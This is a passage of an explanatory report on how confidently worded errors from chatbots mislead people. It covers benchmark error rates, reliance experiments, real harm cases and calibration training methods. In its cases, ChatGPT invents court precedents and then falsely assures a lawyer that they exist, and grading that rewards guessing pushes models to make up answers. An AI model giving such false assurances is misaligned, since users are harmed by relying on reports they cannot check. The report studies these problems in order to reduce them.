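This sense of calibration differs from the calibration of a model's words. A model that says "I don't know" exactly when it doesn't know would have well-calibrated words but be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. Pretraining rewards matching the text, which pushes the model towards guessing, but later training can push it away from guessing. OpenAI's preprint therefore says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It describes a trivial system that never hallucinates: a database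 of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to anything else.

The theorem supports only part of the safety argument. It gives a good reason to expect lasting gaps in what models remember, but not to expect that a finished chatbot will fill them with false statements. If chatbots do, the cause is how developers train them after pretraining, including the right-or-wrong grading that rewards guesses.

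A model could often detect gaps in its own knowledge. The chatbot that gave three birthdays for Kalai would have shown low intrinsic confidence if anyone had compared its answers. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives a similar example in which Claude Sonnet 4's candidates for what PGGB stands for included a Californian energy company and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". Rare facts tend to produce scattered guesses like these. Outdated facts and popular myths are harder to detect because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

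Knowing more can make it harder for a model to recognize what it doesn't know. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. In September 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had measured, 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model that knows very little can still do well by declining to answer.

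### How often current models are wrong

Some older tests suggest that the gaps have almost closed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that should have challenged models for years are now saturated within months, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to be useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from its main index and added a harder one, AA-Omniscience (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, 2026).

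AA-Omniscience consists of expert-level questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's net score and its hallucination rate, from which one can work out the share of right and wrong answers. If $a$ is the share right and $h$ is the hallucination rate, then

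$$\text{net score} = a - h(1-a)$$

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, and has a hallucination rate of 0.11. Together, these figures give an $a$ of about 0.59. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, which is the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in February 2026. The shares are rounded.

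| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| | GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| | Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The last two models are the best evidence that a model can know less without making more false statements. Gemini 4 Carbon knows fewer of the answers than Claude Fable 5.1, yet it makes less than a quarter as many false statements. When it gives a full answer, it is wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Fable 5.1.

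Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If a user relies on every answer and gets nothing from a declined question, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%. But its net score isn't among the three highest, so the score is at most 0.46, which means Argon answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, which is true only if Argon is excluded.

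Tom's Hardware also takes the top score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts. This is fair if reliability means knowing the answer, but Carbon lost most of its points on questions it didn't answer. The 7% figure is a better guide than the score of 54 to whether the answers it does give can be believed.

Models have improved quickly on the original set of 6,000 questions. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The table shows the highest scores in later results from Artificial Analysis.

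| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 56%, Gemini 3 Pro | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| April 2026 | 57%, GPT-5.5 | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| September 2026 | 67%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 44, GPT-6 Astra |

More knowledgeable models are not automatically more candid about what they don't know. In March and September, the most knowledgeable model did not have the best balance of right and wrong answers. The same was true in April, when Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a net score of only 20 despite its record accuracy. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026) notes that it was more knowledgeable than its competitors but also answered wrongly more often and admitted ignorance less often.

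### How to read these error rates

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots mislead their users, because test writers look for questions that models get wrong and replace them when models start getting them right. The best score will therefore tend to stay well below 100% even if models keep improving. The error rate on everyday questions is probably much lower, but people often consult a chatbot because an answer is hard to find, so not all their questions will be easy.

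The tests also provide little information about wording. If a model writes "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1961" and the year is wrong, a grader will probably count the answer as wrong, even though a careful reader would check it. The 22% for Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore an upper limit on its confidently worded errors. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about a quarter of their wrong answers. If Claude Fable 5.1 hedges at a similar rate, the true figure might not be much lower than 22%, but a newer model could behave differently.

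Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 every model scored below 30% on the questions and most had calibration errors above 70%. But they argue that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the largest possible error if they were all right.

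A more direct test is whether models decline to answer when errors are heavily penalized. When Kalai and colleagues added scoring rules to the SimpleQA questions that deducted three times as many points for an error as a right answer earned, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Under the same penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would earn about 0.45 points per question on AA-Omniscience, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 0.02. These results show that at least one recent model can be cautious without becoming useless, but they don't prove that models have become more cautious since February, because the two tests have different questions.

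Developers don't claim to have solved the problem. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the October version of the test, but Mowshowitz reports that Google's documentation still lists hallucinations among the model's limitations.

### What changes when a model can search

Many chatbots can now look things up, which closes many of the gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI's preprint cites several studies in which models hallucinated less when they could search the web or a collection of documents. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, suggest how large the benefit can be. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that some models were getting nearly 100% on the test. Five months later, the best of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested got 71%. The most plausible explanation is that the near-perfect systems could search and these four could not, though OpenAI doesn't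 say which systems it meant.

Search helps only if the model can reach a source that contains the answer. It can't find a private fact without access to the right files, or identify which phone the user owns. It also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's preprint points out that if a search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for admitting this, the model still scores better by making something up.

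Models also make mistakes when the answer is in a text they can consult. In Sánchez's small test with invented financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol got about one question in six wrong. No model could have learned those answers in training, so the test isolates the ability to look things up, although searching financial records may be harder than finding a date on the web.

In an invented example, a model answering from memory gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. With search, it finds a page with the answer for 90 of the questions and reads 90% of those pages correctly. It guesses on the other ten questions and gets one right.

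| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Search, with a guess when it fails | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Search, with "I don't know" when it fails | 81 | 9 | 10 |

Search more than halves the errors in this example. But nine of the remaining errors, or half, come from the ten questions on which the search failed, and the model could avoid all nine by giving up one right answer. Expressing doubt therefore remains useful even if search handles most questions well. It may be more useful per question, because a reader who tries to check one of these answers will probably have trouble finding a source too.

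The other nine errors come from pages that the model misread, so each may carry a link to a real source. Readers could find such errors unusually convincing, since in the 2023 experiment on verifying claims, retrieved passages made people more confident even when they were wrong. A link makes an error easier to catch only if the reader opens it and compares the page with the answer.

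## From a misleading answer to real harm

A confidently worded mistake does no damage until someone acts on it, and the damage may be trivial even then. Whether linguistic miscalibration is a safety risk therefore depends on more than how often models are wrong and how sure they sound. The expected harm over a given period is a product of five quantities:

$$H = N \cdot e \cdot s \cdot r \cdot c$$

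Here $N$ is the number of questions people ask, $e$ is the error rate, $s$ is the share of errors that sound certain, $r$ is the share of those certain-sounding errors that people rely on, and $c$ is the average harm from relying on one. Plain statements count as sounding certain, because people in the Marvin game relied on them almost as readily as on statements that expressed certainty.

### How a better model can do more harm

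The table compares two hypothetical models. The newer one makes half as many errors per question, but it hedges fewer of those errors, and its users have grown used to believing it.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Share of errors that sound certain | 75% | 90% |
| Share of those that people rely on | 60% | 80% |
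| Errors that people act on | 90,000 | 216,000 |
| Average cost of each | $10 | $10 |
| Total harm | $900,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Harm per question | $0.90 | $0.72 |

The average harm per question has fallen slightly, but people ask three times as many questions, so total harm is 2.4 times as high. If the newer model's errors sounded certain and persuaded people only as often as the older model's did, total harm would be $1.35 million. The other $810,000 comes from the newer model's firmer tone and people's greater trust in it. This doesn't make the newer model worse overall, because it also gives 2.7 million right answers, up from 800,000.

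There is a limit to how much tone and trust can offset better accuracy. People act on 45% of the older model's errors, and that share can't rise above 100%. So if the average harm from acting on an error stays the same, cutting the error rate by more than 55% must reduce harm per question, even if people act on every remaining error.

The cost has no such ceiling. People who trust the newer model may start asking it about medicines and contracts, which they would never have asked the older one about. If the average cost rose from $10 to $100, the error rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.25% to bring harm per question back to $0.90.

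Multiplying the average reliance by the average cost of an error can also overstate the harm if people check more carefully when more is at stake. Suppose that 90 of 100 confident errors would cost $1 each and the other ten $1,000 each. If people rely on 80% of the $1 errors and 20% of the $1,000 errors, the expected harm is $2,072. Multiplying the averages gives $74.67 per error, or $7,467 in total, more than three times as much.

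The formula also counts errors that people would have believed in any tone. To isolate the harm caused by the wording, one needs the share of the same errors that people would have relied on if they had carried a hedge, $r'$:

$$H_{\text{wording}} = N \cdot e \cdot s \cdot (r - r') \cdot c$$

For the newer model, this comes to $1.62 million if hedges would have cut reliance from 80% to 20%, but only $135,000 if they would have cut it to 75%. The Marvin game suggests a large drop, while records of real conversations suggest a small one, so estimates of the harm from wording could easily differ by a factor of ten.

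### When the model is nearly always wrong

Two groups of researchers have recently studied how wrong advice affects people's own answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. All participants were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and they could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

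The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants questioned it live. In the others, they saw one of three stored answers to each question. In the last three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

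| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| With confidence ratings, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| With confidence ratings, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| With payment reminders, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| With payment reminders, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
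| Advice shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* highlights that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The 44% is the highest starting rate in any of the experiments, and the accuracy figures are averages over the unpaid groups in three others. The article also states that payment barely helped. This is fair for "I don't know" answers, but payment raised the accuracy of people with AI by 50% to 100%.

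The drop in accuracy matters more than the drop in "I don't know", because it shows that the advice also misled people who would have answered correctly. When the advice appeared automatically and nobody was paid, it added about 53 wrong answers per 100 questions. About 33 of these replaced an "I don't know", and the other 20 replaced correct answers that people knew or could have worked out on their own.

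Unpaid participants with access to AI did about as well as if they had copied its answers. Two of the 18 stored answers would arguably have earned a point under the researchers' marking rules, so someone who copied every answer would have scored up to 11%. The unpaid groups with AI averaged 9%. They were also far more confident than those without AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 in the experiment that measured confidence.

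Following the advice cost the paid participants money. In the last experiment, those without AI lost about four cents on average over the six questions, and those with AI lost about 39 cents. They could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" every time.

These results suggest what happens when a model fails, but they can't show how often that happens. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the six questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these models were often right on five of them. Taking the model's advice would have been sensible if it had usually been right, and the researchers did not test whether people would then abandon "I don't know" as an answer to the same extent.

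The experiments did not vary the wording either. Nearly all the stored answers were plain statements, for example that the team "wears blue uniforms". The experiments therefore confirm that people accept wrong answers that are stated plainly when they don't know the facts themselves, but they don't show whether "I think the uniforms were blue" would have led people to keep their own answers.

### When the model is right half the time

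Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the advice was right, which lets us compare the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. Their 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

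Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, they consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because it gave the same wrong answers that people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already thought that the ball cost ten cents, and then read the same from GPT-4o, counts as following wrong advice. The effect on accuracy is a better measure of harm:

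| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

A right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of reliability, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 36% of the time. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would add about 227 right answers per 1,000 puzzles and lose about 14. Access to it would do more harm than good only if each lost answer did more than about 16 times as much harm as each added one did good, which is implausible for puzzles but quite possible for questions about doses of medicine.

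People check advice more when they have a reason to. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still followed more than half of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Users of real chatbots rarely get such feedback.

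Reliance falls as the stakes rise, so multiplying averages in the harm formula somewhat exaggerates the harm. But the stakes here were only 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and a person deciding about surgery may behave very differently.

Shaw and Nave describe the wrong answers as "confidently presented", but they didn't compare them with hedged ones. Some of the effect might come from the explanations, or from people's general trust in AI, which predicted how often they followed wrong advice. So neither group of researchers has measured how much of the harm comes from confident wording.

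### Three cases of people acting on an answer

Documented cases can show what happens outside the laboratory, but not how often. For each case, it helps to ask whether a different tone would have prevented the harm.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks.

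The physicians did not have a record of his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer was not exactly false, but it answered a different question from the one the man presumably had in mind. Adding "I'm not certain" would have been odd, because the chemistry was not in doubt. The response needed to include either a question about what he wanted the substance for or a statement that the answer did not apply to food. This resembles the incomplete questions that Sadi and colleagues tested, where the models' responses rarely included the assumptions behind them. The man also took a risk by experimenting on himself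 for three months without asking a doctor.

Confident language played a clearer part in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York court case. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. It invented several, and they ended up in a court filing. Schwartz later testified that he had searched for one of the decisions and couldn't find it, but had never thought ChatGPT could make one up. When he asked whether that decision was real, ChatGPT said it was, and said the others were in the standard legal databases.

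The damage could not have happened without the invented decisions. But Schwartz doubted one of them and asked ChatGPT about it, and the chatbot's assurance settled his doubt. If ChatGPT had answered that it couldn't confirm the decision existed, he might well have dropped the citation.

The passenger's lawyers had other chances to stop, when the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the decisions and when the judge ordered copies. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions even after the court questioned them. The passenger probably lost nothing because of the invented decisions, since the judge dismissed his claim because it was filed too late.

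The most recent case is the rescue of three novice hikers on Mount Shasta in California at the end of August 2026. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini to plan their route and decide what to pack. The office said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed. The hikers left camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, expecting an eight-hour ascent, and reached the summit at 7 p.m.

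One of them injured his knee on the way down in the dark, and they wandered off the route into a steep canyon, where they spent the night. Engadget's *PSA* adds that they had no warm clothing, that the phone they used for navigation died, and that the descent with the rescuers took nine more hours. It also attributes the eight-hour estimate to Gemini. The sheriff's statement, as ABC News quotes it, says the ascent was "planned" for eight hours but doesn't say who made the estimate.

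Wherever the estimate came from, the hikers could see by 11 a.m. that it was wrong. They kept climbing for another eight hours, although the sheriff's office advises anyone who hasn't reached the summit by noon to turn back. A hedge on the estimate would have given them no information they couldn't get from their watches. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, similarly says in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions.

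The advice on food and water is different because nobody can correct it halfway up a mountain. If Gemini had written that it was unsure how much the hikers needed and suggested asking the ranger station, they might have called before leaving. The news reports don't quote Gemini's answers, so it may have done this. In Complex's *Three Novice Hikers Rescued From Mount Shasta After Trusting AI*, Sheriff Jeremiah LaRue blames AI's tendency to give people favourable information and make them feel "kind of invincible". This is the closest any official came to blaming the tone, but he was describing AI in general. One of the hikers said they had relied too much on AI "rather than our own critical thinking".

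A hedge might therefore have prevented the trouble in the law case and some of the trouble on Mount Shasta. It would probably not have prevented the poisoning unless it had mentioned food. In each case, the people could also have asked someone who knew before they acted. The wording may still have been a cause, since an accident can have several necessary causes.

### Safety risk or quality defect?

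Most product faults are quality defects that only reduce the product's value, such as a chatbot giving the wrong color for a football shirt. A fault becomes a safety risk when it can injure people or cause them serious losses before they notice anything wrong. The case for treating confident errors as a safety risk is based on how many people they reach, how bad the worst ones are, and how hard they are to notice.

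Harm that rarely follows from any single answer can still happen every day if a model answers enough questions. Suppose that one answer in ten million leads to a serious injury. A human adviser who answered 20 questions a day for 40 years would have about a 3% chance of ever causing one. A service that answered a billion questions a day would cause about 100 every day. A model can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas human advisers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

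The worst errors matter more than the typical ones, because a few very harmful mistakes can outweigh millions of harmless ones. Their rarity also makes the risk hard to measure. A developer could review 10,000 conversations and find nothing worse than a wrong birthday, even if the service was injuring someone every day.

The strongest reason to call miscalibration a safety risk is probably that it is hard to detect. A false answer in a confident tone looks just like a true one. Officials also see only the cases that go badly wrong, since nobody is likely to report bad advice that merely leaves a hiker thirsty. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Meyers had seen three incidents involving AI in 2026, the first year he had seen any. Besides the rescue, one visitor carried a very poor AI-generated map, and another camped in a prohibited area and said ChatGPT had told her she could.

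People who see miscalibration as only a quality defect can argue that adults are responsible for what they do with information. The judge in the Avianca case took this view of lawyers, seeing nothing wrong in principle with using a reliable AI tool but holding that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. This is reasonable for professionals, who have training and access to databases. It's harder to apply to someone who doesn't know enough to see that a question needs checking. The experiments also suggest that following wrong advice is normal behavior rather than unusual carelessness, and engineers usually design for normal behavior.

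Many chatbots already warn users that they can make mistakes, and the sheriff's office told hikers "to never rely solely on AI". A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so users still have to decide what to check. Checking everything would remove most of the benefit of using a chatbot, and users who get good answers for a month will probably stop noticing the warning. If the model can tell which answers are doubtful, hedging those answers is more useful.

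The objection that chatbots do more good than harm overall is harder to dismiss. In the puzzle experiments, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy, and current models are right far more often than that on everyday questions. People without a chatbot may have no better source, or may find a bad website. But a product can do more good than harm and still carry a safety risk, as cars and medicines do, and manufacturers still have to fix dangerous faults in them. Net benefit is a good argument against withdrawing chatbots or making them hedge so much that people stop using them, but it doesn't justify leaving misleading wording in place when developers can easily correct it.

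Whether to call miscalibration a "safety risk" should therefore depend on how the model is used. The label fits when a chatbot gives advice that people can't easily check, on matters where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, but it's an exaggeration for film trivia.

### How official bodies classify it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes confident errors among the 12 risks in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use generative AI. It calls this risk "confabulation" and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. NIST suggests that people often believe such content because the response sounds confident. It covers overreliance under a separate risk, for problems in how people and AI systems work together.

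The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts invented information and misleading advice as malfunctions. It lists people's tendency to accept AI output without enough scrutiny among the systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy.

Both documents therefore support treating confident errors as a safety issue, but neither has a separate category for a mismatch between how certain a model sounds and what it knows. As a result, a company could report fewer false answers under one heading and offer users training under the other without checking whether its model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

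## Ways to match words to knowledge, and what they cost

A developer who wants a model to sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong can intervene during training, after the model has written its answer, in the tests that compare models, or on the screen where people read the answer. Experiments on the first three have mostly gone well, though they required extra computing or some loss of accuracy. Changes to the screen have had less predictable effects because they work only if readers respond as the designer hoped.

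### A reward for stating the right confidence

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model claims to be 51% or 100% sure of it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a reward that depends on the claim as well. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the training software calculates

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

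where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the penalty that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence loses 0.81.

Suppose that the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

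Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q = p$. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the expected score is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Training doesn't require knowing $p$ in advance. If the answers the model marks "90%" are right only 60% of the time, stating a lower confidence will score better, and training will push the model towards it.

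The other term, $p^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also gains by giving its best answer. That gain depends on the weight of the penalty. If a developer doubled the weight, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$, even if the model stated its confidence correctly. The model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a reward of zero. A penalty with a weight of one or less never creates this incentive.

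The method needs questions whose answers software can check, and a model calibrated on those questions may not stay calibrated on others. It also trains the model's numeric confidence scores, not its wording. When researchers amplified internal features of the small model, its hedging words and numeric scores responded very differently to the same change, so a developer who wants better wording still has to turn the scores into words.

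### Training a model to predict its own faithfulness

Liu and colleagues trained models mainly towards the faithfulness standard, using a method they call reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The training works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question and attaches a confidence score to each sentence.
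2. The software estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence by resampling. It then calculates $F$, the share of sentences whose stated score is close to that estimate.
3. The model predicts $F$ for its own answer. Call the prediction $\hat F$.
4. The software rewards answers for faithful scores, and also for being correct, calibrated and in the required format. Among the answers with above-average faithfulness, it gives extra weight to those with an accurate prediction.

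The size of the extra weight depends on

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

The software multiplies an answer's lead in faithfulness over the group average by $1 + Z$. For example, suppose two answers are both 0.2 above the average, and 80% of the scores in each are faithful. If the model predicted 80% for the first and 20% for the second, their leads become 0.40 and 0.33, so training reinforces the first more strongly. The idea is that a model that can predict how faithful its confidence scores are has learned something about how to make them faithful.

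The researchers trained four small open-weight models on 2,000 questions from one data set, PopQA, and tested them on ten data sets. The table shows the two largest models' average scores across those ten. Faithfulness is the cMFG\* score described earlier, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between intrinsic confidence and correctness, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
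|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards, no extra weight | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | Metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards, no extra weight | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | Metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Neither model was less accurate than its original version, but Qwen was two points less accurate than when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Earlier methods lowered Qwen's accuracy more, from 55% to 51% with *MetaFaith*'s prompts and to 38% with training on examples of hedged answers.

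The paper's largest reported improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning was 63%, for Qwen. For Llama it was about 9%. Ordinary training raised Qwen's faithfulness from 0.53 to 0.75 on the data set used for training, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.20 on a set of questions about hallucinations. Most of the 63% therefore reflects better generalization, which matters for a product that has to answer questions on any subject.

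Faithful words can still be a poor guide to the truth. After metacognitive feedback, Llama's stated confidence matched its intrinsic confidence well, but that intrinsic confidence had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. With ordinary training, Llama's words were less faithful but its intrinsic confidence was more accurate, and a reader might well prefer that version.

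The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues asked the model to rate how well its wording matched its confidence on each candidate question, and used the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%, a drop that the faithfulness score alone would not reveal.

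The trained models scored well above much larger ones, including GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though both had *MetaFaith*'s prompts. These comparisons are less impressive than they look because, by the earlier calculation, a model that always said "fifty-fifty" would score about 0.75 if its intrinsic confidence covered the whole scale. The better evidence is that the trained models' stated confidence followed their intrinsic confidence at every level, including the low levels where the original models did badly.

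Liu and colleagues turned the scores into words by having a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite each answer with hedges that match the scores. Faithfulness hardly changed, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. When people compared the results with answers from the method that trains on hedged examples, they found the rewritten ones more natural in 98% of cases and more helpful in 95%. That method tends to repeat the same few phrases, so its style was probably easy to improve on. Because the rewriting is a separate step, a developer can also adjust the hedges for doctors or schoolchildren without repeating the training.

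### Rewriting the answer

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and edit what it writes. Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, a method from Yeh and colleagues, takes an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, corrects that estimate, and looks up wording to match.

Agreement between repeated answers was the signal that worked best. The software samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning and keeps one from the largest group. If 16 of the 20 give 1961 as someone's birth year, the raw confidence $\mu$ is 0.8.

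The software then corrects the raw confidence with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known:

$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b$$

Fitting sets $w$ and $b$ so that the corrected confidence $\mu'$ predicts as well as possible which answers are right. With invented values of $w = 0.7$ and $b = -0.6$, a raw confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.59.

The software chooses words for 0.59 from a list of hedges. The researchers had collected these from three frontier models, inserted each hedge into a range of statements, and had three small language models estimate how sure the results sounded. The software selects the five hedges whose estimates average closest to 0.59 and vary by a suitable amount. Another model then rewrites the answer using them. When Yeh and colleagues tried this without the lookup, giving the rewriting model only the corrected confidence and letting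 it choose its own hedges, the wording followed the confidence much less closely.

They tested the method on five open-weight models. The table shows how much it reduced the calibration error of the wording, depending on which questions they used to fit the correction:

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50% | 31% | 34% |
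| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The wording improved even when the correction was fitted on a different kind of question. On exam questions, the correction fitted on misconceptions worked better than the one fitted on other exam questions. Yeh and colleagues attribute such cases to a bias on the target questions that is too weak to fit a correction to.

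These reductions may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same three small models rated the hedges for the list and judged how sure the rewritten answers sounded. The researchers checked these models against human ratings, but that may not fully remove the bias.

The more basic limit, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the wording can't be better than the signal behind it. The correction changes the numbers but still gives equal numbers to answers with equal signals. Suppose a model gives the same answer all 20 times on each of 100 questions, and 85 of these answers are right. At best, the software can word all 100 as about 85% likely. The average will be correct, but the 15 errors will get the same mild hedge as the 85 right answers, so a popular myth could be worded as confidently as the capital of France.

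When $w$ is positive, the correction also keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To do that, the developer needs a better signal, such as the result of a web search that checks the claim.

The agreement signal also takes a lot of computation, since the system writes 20 answers for every one it shows, then sorts and rewrites them. A model trained by Liu and colleagues' method does most of that computation once, during training, and afterwards needs only one answer and one rewrite. Rewriting has the advantage that a company can apply it to a model it cannot retrain.

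### Stating the penalty in the question

Better-calibrated models will still look worse on tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rule in each question. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer lose $L$ points. By the earlier rule for penalized guessing, answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the probability of being right is above $t = L/(1+L)$.

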